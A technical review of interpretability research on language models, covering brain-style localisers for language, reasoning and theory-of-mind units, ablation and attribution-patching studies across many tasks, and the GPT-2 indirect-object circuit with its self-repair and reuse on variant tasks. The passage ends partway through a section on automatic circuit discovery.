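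Ten of the models then went through ablation tests, including one on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in grammar, where guessing would score 50%. The models averaged 82.7% when intact, 58.7% without their top 1% of language units, and 80.8% without the same number of random units. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with the lazy dog, but without its language units it mostly repeated the word "fool". In Gemma-2B, removing only 46 units lowered the BLiMP score from 81% to 56%. Other models were less affected, and GPT-2 XL still scored 75% without its top 1% of language units.

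The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to equations, computer code or scrambled sentences, much as the human language network does. This is good evidence that the units matter, but weaker evidence that they serve language specifically. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the ablated models could no longer understand their input and so failed at any task given in words. By contrast, people with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic.

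Random units are also a fairly weak control. Some units in the residual stream may have much larger values than others or affect many later components. If the sentence contrast tends to select these units, removing them would do more damage than removing random ones, whatever they represent. A stricter control would match the random units to the selected ones on typical size.

### What the reasoning localiser compared

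For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted an arithmetic task that neuroscientists use to find the multiple-demand network. The hard condition had 100 problems with numbers between 100 and 200, and the easy condition had 100 with numbers between 1 and 20. Both used addition and subtraction problems written in words. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over all the tokens in a problem, then ranked the units by t as before.

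Both conditions therefore used the same kind of task, and the contrast was meant to vary difficulty. But the hard problems also had larger numbers, so a unit that responds to any three-digit number would get a high t even if it contributed nothing to the calculation. Size is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since 150 − 149 counts as hard and 17 + 18 as easy.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026), used a different contrast to find multiple-demand units, comparing multi-step arithmetic with questions about short stories. These tasks differ in both content and difficulty, so the units found may respond to numbers, to difficulty or to both. They may therefore not be equivalent to the multiple-demand units reported in the earlier study.

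The social localiser targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It has ten stories in which someone holds a false belief and ten in which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. Both kinds of story involve a wrong representation of the world, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind.

### Why few models passed

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested these two localisers on ten models trained to follow instructions. They found signs of units specialised for reasoning in three models and for social inference in four. They suggest that such systems may be sparser than the language network or harder to find, and note that none of their models had more than 13 billion parameters.

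Some of the models had little ability to lose. Falcon-7B scored 24.8% on the mathematics benchmark, MATH, which is about chance because every question had four options. In other models, almost any damage was harmful. Ablating the selected units in Qwen2.5-3B lowered its score by 9.0 points, and ablating random units lowered it by 9.4.

Twenty stories are also very few for ranking more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit had a real preference between the two kinds of story, about one in a hundred would reach a t-value of 2.6 by chance, and those would be the top 1%. The paper suggests that the small number of stories may explain why the social units were more scattered across layers than the others.

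MATH sorts its questions into five levels of difficulty, so it offers a rare test of whether localised units matter more when a task gets harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected ablation to reduce accuracy more at the higher levels, and they name Phi-3.5-Mini as one of three models where it did. The table below gives the results for that model. The last column divides the loss in accuracy by the model's original lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

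| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 52.33 | 38.37 | 13.96 | 51% |
| 2 | 41.50 | 32.31 | 9.19 | 56% |
| 3 | 40.45 | 33.90 | 6.55 | 42% |
| 4 | 35.11 | 28.44 | 6.67 | 66% |
| 5 (hardest) | 31.91 | 27.33 | 4.58 | 66% |

After the ablation, the model lost the most points on the easiest questions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. As a share of the original lead, the loss was somewhat greater on the hardest questions, although the trend is uneven. Neither measure is very reliable at level 5, because the model has so little accuracy to lose there. None of the ten models lost steadily more points from level 1 to level 5.

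The social results have a similar problem. After its social units were ablated, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell from 51% to 18% on false-belief questions but rose from 86% to 98% on true-belief questions. A model that always answered with the object's current location would show the same pattern, so the ablation probably pushed the model towards that answer. Ablating random units had almost the same effect. LLaMA-3.1-8B gives better evidence for specialised units, since its accuracy on false-belief questions fell 16 points when its social units were ablated and only 4 when random units were.

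### Comparing the selected units with the lowest-ranked ones

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the reasoning and social localisers more thoroughly. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. In each model, they set the highest-ranked 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing the lowest-ranked 1% and a random 1%, drawn 15 times. They measured the damage on three benchmarks for false beliefs and three for mathematical and visual reasoning.

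Ablating the top units did not reliably do more damage than ablating either of the other sets. On MATH, ablating the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than ablating the top ones. Jamaa and colleagues also found that ablating the reasoning units lowered accuracy on all three social benchmarks more than ablating the social units did.

They describe the lowest-ranked units as the least active during the task, and are surprised that these units matter. The formula for t suggests a simpler explanation. A unit that is inactive in both conditions has a t of about 0, so it ranks near the middle. The lowest-ranked units have strongly negative t, such as one that averages 1 on hard sums and 5 on easy sums. Units like this respond more strongly to easy sums, so it isn't surprising that removing them harms mathematics. A unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones also gets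 a negative t, although it responds more strongly to the hard ones. A test of inactive units would have to use those with t near zero and little activity in either condition.

This weakens the comparison with the lowest-ranked units, but not the comparison with random units or the one between the two localisers, which both count against using activation as evidence of function. A difference in activation is only correlational evidence, and doesn't show whether later layers use the unit's value. The contrast would also miss the units that matter most for a calculation if they were equally active on hard and easy sums.

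The null result has some weaknesses. Jamaa and colleagues made the models answer by generating a letter, so any ablation that stopped a model from following this instruction would lower its score, whichever units they removed. If random ablation already does a lot of damage, a small specific effect is hard to see. The reasoning localiser used 200 problems and the social one only 20 stories, which may be why removing the reasoning units did more damage even on social questions. Removing the units found by the language localiser had done more damage than removing random units in every model, but this study did not retest that localiser.

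### Theory of mind and indirect meaning

People seem to use overlapping brain regions to reason about beliefs (theory of mind) and to work out what a speaker means by an indirect remark (pragmatics). Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models also share mechanisms between the two. They first compared models' accuracy on both abilities and found a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

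Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a correlation like this is weak evidence about mechanisms. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore controlled for the size and type of model, and found that scores on theory of mind predicted scores on pragmatics better than two tests of general language ability did. One of those tests was BLiMP. The ten intact models that AlKhamissi and colleagues studied all scored between 80% and 86% on it, so BLiMP scores may vary too little between models to be a strong predictor. General reasoning ability could also explain part of the link between theory of mind and pragmatics.

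They also found no difference in accuracy between the two kinds of task after accounting for the model. However, the interval around that estimate runs from −0.74 to 0.67 in log-odds, which is wide enough to include a difference between 50% and 66% correct. Two abilities can also have equal scores without sharing any mechanism.

To gather internal evidence, Tsvilodub and colleagues built a much larger social localiser. Its four sets of materials are based on brain-imaging experiments and cover false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition, partly to avoid stories in the models' training data. With this localiser, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which the ten-story version mostly did not provide. They describe their evidence that pragmatics shares these mechanisms as suggestive.

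The small number of stories may therefore explain part of the earlier problem. It can't explain all of it, since the reasoning localiser had 100 problems in each condition and still did no better than random selection.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, replaced the activation contrast with attribution patching, so their ranking depends on each unit's estimated effect on the answer as well as on its activation. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains:

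- Formal reasoning had 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and code.
- Language had 8 tasks, mostly on grammatical agreement.
- Physical reasoning had 9 tasks, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning had 9 tasks on emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers. In one pair, the model must identify how Ali feels after winning a competition in one prompt and losing it in the other. In another pair, the model must calculate 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Han and colleagues calculated an attribution score for every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, then added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs. They kept the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

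They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets for every two tasks. They also ablated each set while the model ran on a different task from the one used to find it, giving the set's neurons the values they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. If the neurons matter for that task, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
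|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference between domains appeared in all six models, and the supplement's averages over models are similar, at 23.5 and 2.7 points. When Han and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the tasks by overlap alone, the groups nearly matched the four domains.

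The averages in the last row depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average drop from ablation within domains would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Several of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of sum in symbols and in words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between ablation effects within and across domains was not statistically significant.

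Han and colleagues conclude that the models' organisation mirrors that of the human brain. They assigned the tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but acknowledge that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The study therefore compares the models partly with predictions about the human brain rather than measurements of it.

### How much overlap this is

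Suppose two tasks have sets of equal size and share a fraction s of each. Their Jaccard overlap is J = s / (2 − s), which rearranges to

s = 2J / (1 + J)

An overlap of 12.9% therefore means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of each set, and an overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks in different domains share about 6%. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, that is roughly 300 and 76 shared neurons.

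Two random sets, each containing 0.1% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.05% on average, or one or two neurons. Tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would, and tasks in the same domain about 260 times as much. This baseline is a little too low because most of the selected neurons are in the middle and late layers. If they all came from a quarter of the layers, chance overlap would be four times higher, but the overlap across domains would still be about 15 times chance.

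Both of the paper's descriptions are therefore fair, within limits. Different domains use largely distinct neurons, but so do different tasks within a domain. On average, 77% of one such task's top neurons are not among another's. An engineer who located arithmetic neurons using one task would find less than a quarter of them among the top neurons for a typical other formal reasoning task.

The separation also depends on how many neurons one counts:

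| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues suggest that larger sets include weaker, less specialised neurons, and add that overlap must rise as sets become large. At 5%, the overlap expected by chance is still small. Subtracting it leaves about 11.5% overlap within domains and 7.6% across them, so most of the loss of separation is not due to chance. Ablation results were similar in Qwen2.5-32B, the only model they tested at several thresholds. Removing the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered scores by 43 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 17 points on tasks in other domains. The strongest neurons are quite specific to a domain, much more so than the larger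 population of weaker ones.

The size of the ablation effect also depends on the method. Giving a neuron its value from the other prompt supplies evidence for the wrong answer, which does more harm than removing the neuron's contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method lowered formal reasoning scores within the domain by 32.9 points. Replacing the same activations with their average lowered them by 8.0 points, and setting them to zero by 6.2. The difference between domains appeared with all three methods, but the figure of 25.9 seems to greatly overstate how much the models depend on any one task's top neurons.

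### Controls for meaning and ability

Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, with social tasks mentioning people and feelings and physical tasks mentioning objects and materials. Neurons that respond to those topics might therefore produce the same groups even if they play no part in reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by measuring the similarity between the tasks' prompts in four ways, from shared words to a model of sentence meaning, and clustering the tasks by each measure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the four domains and 0 is chance, clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while clustering by sentence meaning, the best of the four similarity measures, scored 0.39.

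They also fitted a regression and found that belonging to the same domain predicted overlap even after controlling for similarity, whichever measure of similarity they used. Two tasks in the same domain overlapped by an extra 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for the three measures based on words, but by only 0.14 after controlling for sentence meaning. Meaning therefore probably accounts for a fair part of the pattern, though not all of it.

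A different control used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and can't do most of the tasks. It got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time in language, but at most 9% of the time in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It scored below chance there because it tended to rank the same answer higher for both prompts. Its neurons still overlapped 2.7 times as much within domains as across them, but mostly because of the language tasks, and the ratio fell to 1.6 without them.

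Han and colleagues infer that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the tasks. This is plausible, and their result counts against the idea that any model would show these divisions on these prompts. But GPT-2 Small also differs from the other models in its training data and its lack of instruction training. Attribution patching also has little difference to attribute when a model hardly distinguishes between two prompts, so the pattern might be weak even if the model had some specialised neurons. A large model that fails at one domain would be a better control.

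None of these controls fully accounts for the type of answer each task requires. Attribution was measured just before the answer, and the score depends on the logits of the two possible answers. Neurons that help output numbers could therefore rank highly on many arithmetic tasks, whatever the calculation. The similarity measures used only the prompts, so they can't remove this effect. Asking for the same sum both as a number and as a choice between two words could test for it.

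### How separate language is from reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models without their language units failed at everything, while Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. The two groups mean different things by "language". AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with nonwords, which selects units that a model may need to process any meaningful text. Han and colleagues contrasted phrases such as "the key" and "the keys", which differ in little except number, so they selected neurons that help choose between "is" and "are", and a model can lose some of that ability and still follow a question about physics.

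The ablation method could also have contributed. Two sums that differ in one number have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar has almost the same value on both, and swapping them changes little. But when Han and colleagues replaced the values with averages or zeros instead, other domains still lost only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the choice of neurons is probably the more important difference.

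Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle studied the same division in a 2026 paper, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*. According to Han and colleagues, the paper compared circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with circuits for functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts, and found only some separation. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines abilities that depend on different brain networks.

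Combining the formal, physical and social reasoning tasks of Han and colleagues into a single category lowers the average overlap within it from about 13% to about 8%. But that category's overlap with language remains at 1.0%, so by their measurements language would still look clearly separate, and the broad category can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of tasks may also matter. Six of the eight language tasks in the newer study come from BLiMP, and three of those test agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows. A more varied set of language tasks would probably overlap less. A method whose threshold keeps more of the network will also find more sharing. The type of component matters too. Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, of which Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million, compared with 5,120 attention heads. A head that fetches information from earlier in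 the text could serve both grammar and arithmetic, and an analysis of neurons would not detect it. To find out which of these choices matters most, someone would need to run both methods on the same tasks and models.

### Difficulty stayed constant

Han and colleagues did not vary difficulty within any task. They treated sums with two numbers and sums with three as separate tasks, but averaged their overlap with that of all the other formal tasks. They also excluded much of what the models find hard, because they kept an item only if the model answered both prompts correctly, and a task only if the model did so on at least 60% of the task's pairs. Multiplication and division with three numbers in words met that threshold in only one of the six models.

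The two prompts in each pair are equally difficult, so comparing them removes the effect of difficulty from the measurement. In a pair such as 149 + 577 + 205 and 149 + 574 + 205, a neuron that becomes active because there are three numbers to add has the same activation on both prompts. Its attribution score is therefore zero, however much the answer depends on it. Comparing such pairs is a sensible way to isolate the neurons that determine a particular answer, but it can't find neurons that respond to how demanding the task is.

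It is therefore not yet clear that the formal reasoning neurons are a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, although Han and colleagues pair the two. If language models had a network that responds to difficulty whatever the content, hard physical and social questions should engage it too, and the overlap between domains should increase as questions get harder. Averaging over questions the models mostly get right could easily hide both effects.

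A direct test would split each task's items by difficulty, for example by the number of carries in a sum, and find the top neurons separately for the easy and hard items. The overlap between the two sets needs a baseline, because the ranking of neurons also varies with the sample of prompts. The baseline could be the overlap between the top neurons for two random samples of equal difficulty, much as Gao and colleagues compared voxels across two tasks with voxels across two runs of one task.

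## The indirect-object circuit when the sentence changes

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out in unusual detail how this is done by GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the other name, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

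A simple algorithm for the task is to list the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements this algorithm. Other researchers have since tested the circuit on altered sentences and on a different task, so we can ask separately whether the heads and the algorithm stay the same.

### One sentence, head by head

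Researchers number heads by layer, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
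| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Do little until the name-movers stop working |

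Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the model's output with path patching. This is a form of activation patching in which a head's replaced output reaches only one chosen destination, such as the logits or the input of a particular later head. It shows which heads affect the model's output directly and which do so through other heads.

The computation begins at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and signal its position. Induction heads detect the repeat indirectly, using information about "John" that a previous-token head has already attached to the next word, "went". Induction heads normally continue repeated text, which here would mean raising the logit of "went", but in this circuit their output marks "John" as a repeat. The same heads therefore have two functions even before the task changes, and Wang and colleagues did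 not work out how the second one operates.

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads pick up this signal from the second "John" (the S stands for subject). They alter the name-movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads supply two kinds of information, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. They separated the two by copying in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, and summarised the results as

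logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it is about an unrelated name and −1 if it is about the other name. Position information matters more than twice as much as name information. The logit difference hardly changed when the copied outputs came from sentences with longer openings (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the heads seem to use the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their absolute position. This part of the circuit therefore still works under at least one way of lengthening the sentence.

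The name-movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name-movers make the name they attend to less likely, and the researchers speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

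With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. This score can be misleading, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model but was clearly worse at predicting the effect of removing further heads. The 26-head circuit has the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the results stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The full model probably has other ways of doing the task that the 26 heads don't include.

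### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss, an effect researchers now call self-repair. Wang and colleagues labeled eight of these heads backup name-movers. The number is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on an effect-size threshold, and only four of the eight behave much like the heads they replace.

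*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured more closely how the backup heads take over from the name-movers. Removing the name-movers lowered the logit difference on the paper's prompts from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backup heads' direct contribution to it from 0.57 to 1.68. Judged by this ablation alone, the name-movers would account for about 11% of the behaviour. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each separately. The measured importance of either group therefore depends on whether the other is intact.

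To test whether the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers but held the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. Ablating other sets of three heads at similar depths did similar damage but did not activate the same backups. The response therefore seems to depend on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the ablation does.

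Negative heads contribute to self-repair too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of self-repair in this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. If the name-movers stop promoting "Mary", there is less to suppress, and the negative heads attend to "Mary" less. The backup heads attend to the name more, so the recovery involves at least two mechanisms.

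Whether any head really switches on is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model, pushing against the components they later seem to replace. Ablation removes what they were responding to, so their opposition shrinks and can turn into support. To test this, they varied a component's activation gradually. Let a be its value on one prompt and a′ its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Setting the activation to v then gives a dose of

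λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

The dose is 1 if the activation keeps its normal value, 0 halfway between the two prompts and −1 at the partner's value. If a later component switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that it mostly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

A negative γ means the component helps more as the signal weakens. Most of their evidence comes from neurons in four larger models that judge statements true or false. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with a negative γ. If they are right, the backups show graded engagement more than recruitment. The figures from Gong and colleagues fit this fairly well, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and responded more strongly as more name-movers were removed.

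This account also suggests why self-repair might vary with the prompt. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on one prompt and −4 on its partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 0. If the two values are 6 and −2, setting it to zero gives a dose of −0.5. With γ = −1, the later component's contribution rises by 1 in the first case and by 1.5 in the second, although the researcher set the activation to zero both times. When the two values are close together, the dose can become so large that the straight line no longer holds. A comparison of easy and hard prompts could therefore show different amounts of self-repair because the ablation was stronger on one of them.

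Evidence from other prompts and models suggests that self-repair is common but uneven. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured it on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families. When many of the heads in later layers were ablated, the rest of the model partly compensated, but the logits still changed noticeably. Gong and colleagues scored heads by how much more they mattered after other heads were removed, then tested whether these scores predicted which heads would compensate on new prompts. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but averaged only 0.12. Backup heads identified on one set of prompts may therefore poorly predict which heads compensate on another.

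Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that one attention layer compensated for another in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

### When both names appear more than once

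The algorithm relies on only one of the names being repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating "Mary" as well, in an added sentence about Mary having a good day just before John hands over the milk. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. A control passage with an extra "John" instead of an extra "Mary" caused no such drop, so the added sentence was not itself the cause. The drop is expected if the model uses this algorithm, but the algorithm doesn't explain why the model is still right the other 77% of the time.

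Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on two variants of passages like these, with 200 prompts for each. One variant puts "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, so both names appear twice. The other also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice. In both variants, dropping every repeated name leaves no answer. In the second, dropping only the most repeated name leaves "John", which is wrong.

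| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model | New circuit | Connections in the circuit for these sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | n/a | 110 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 120 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 130 |

Measured by logit difference, the original circuit did much better than the full model on both variants, although it should have failed if it worked as described. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, and named the effect S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject.

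To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the signal on every connection outside it with an average. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit's only route into the duplicate-token and induction heads starts at the second "John". In the new sentences, the second "Mary" would normally affect the same heads, but the test averages out that signal. Because of this averaging, these heads detect only the repeated "John", the S-inhibition heads suppress "John", and the name-movers copy "Mary", which is the correct answer.

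S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the effect clearly. In the full model it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to "John" in both, which may be why the full model still tends to answer correctly. Nainani and colleagues write that the model picks "Mary" about 89% of the time when both names appear twice. That figure seems to be the probability implied by the average logit difference of 2.12, not the share of correct answers.

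Their paper presents the circuit's performance as part of a surprising ability to generalise, but S2 hacking is stronger evidence against generalisation than for it. The circuit did well because it lacked information that the full model uses, so its score is weak evidence of how the model handles these sentences.

Nainani and colleagues found stronger evidence for reuse when they searched for new circuits. They restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" and repeated the path patching to look for other heads. All 26 original heads and all their connections remained, and no new heads were needed. Each extra "Mary" added ten connections. The Jaccard overlap with the original circuit is 1 for heads, and for connections it is 0.92 on the first variant and 0.85 on the second. The added connections lower the circuit's performance on the task, which brings it closer to the model's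 performance.

The search began with the original circuit, so it was more likely to keep the old parts than an independent search would have been. The new circuits reproduce only 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% on the original sentences. Parts outside the circuits probably matter more in the variants, perhaps the MLP neurons, which neither study examined closely.

It is also unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues found that the model did better when "Mary" came first in the passage. They suspect that previous-token head 2.2 causes this difference, because it attended much more to whichever name came first, but their only evidence is this attention pattern. The original algorithm does not use the order of the names.

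The list of heads therefore carries over to the new sentences better than the algorithm proposed to explain how they work together. The labels for individual heads are still fairly accurate, but some are too narrow. Nainani and colleagues dropped the "S" from "S-inhibition" because these heads can suppress either name in the new sentences. An engineer could have used the list to find the relevant heads, but the algorithm would have led them to expect the model to fail on sentences that it usually gets right.

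### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, changed the task much more. In Colored Objects, the model gets a solved example, then reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on the table, and must give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first confirmed that GPT-2 Medium has much the same circuit for names. One difference was that its negative head attends to "John" instead of "Mary", which helps the model by making the wrong answer less likely.

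The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of these belong to both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 0.04.

- The shared heads include the duplicate-token and induction heads, which now detect that "pencil" appears twice, and the mover heads, which copy colours instead of names.
- Only the name task uses the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head.
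- Only the colour task uses three content-gatherer heads, which attend to the object in the question and direct the mover heads towards its colour.

On the colour task, the model reuses part of the indirect-object circuit but substitutes content gatherers for inhibition heads. Content gatherers direct the model toward the right answer, whereas inhibition heads direct it away from the wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing among the three colours at random. Blocking this attention in three random heads from the same layers had no effect.

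Even when intact, the model got only 49.6% right, though it always named one of the three colours on the table. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues suspected that these heads could still work if they attended to the right words. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

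This intervention helps show what the heads do, but it didn't make the model itself better at the task, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. Steering only the negative head raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Steering only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The inhibition heads apparently perform the same operation on names and colours, but don't receive the input they need on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about the question arrives too late, because the content gatherers are in almost the same layers as the inhibition heads.

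Some pairs of tasks share less. Merullo and colleagues also studied a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one. Of the 18 components in that circuit, 3 were also in the circuit for names and 4 in the one for colours. The circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components, of which 4 were shared with both the name and colour circuits. Those four were all mover heads, while the rest of the circuit consisted largely of MLP layers. The researchers had picked the colour task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for names.

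A preliminary comparison suggests that the two tasks share fewer of their most important heads in larger GPT-2 models. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in each task, names and colours had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Half of the top ten for names in GPT-2 XL still acted as positive or negative movers on the colour task, but other heads mattered more. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more heads able to do the same job, so different tasks are less likely to depend on the same ones. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and even GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019. If the trend does continue, a description of what mover heads do should carry over to current models better than a list of which heads do it.

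## How often a circuit carries over to variants of its own task

Nainani and colleagues tested one circuit on two kinds of altered sentence. To find out how often circuits carry over in general, researchers need many tasks, many variants and an automatic way to find a circuit for each.

Nearly all the automatic methods estimate how much each connection in the model matters to the answer on each prompt in a dataset, usually by attribution patching. They then average each connection's scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked connections, typically the smallest set that reaches a faithfulness of about 0.8. This produces a single circuit for the whole dataset, however varied the prompts are.

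Averaging hides differences between prompts. Suppose one connection scores 1 on the first half of the prompts and 0 on the second half, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.5 throughout. All three average 0.5, so they enter the circuit together, and the circuit doesn't show that the first two are never important on the same prompt.

### One circuit for two tasks

In their work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues applied this procedure to a dataset that deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, then must complete "Box D contains the". They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients, and kept the top 5%.

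| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

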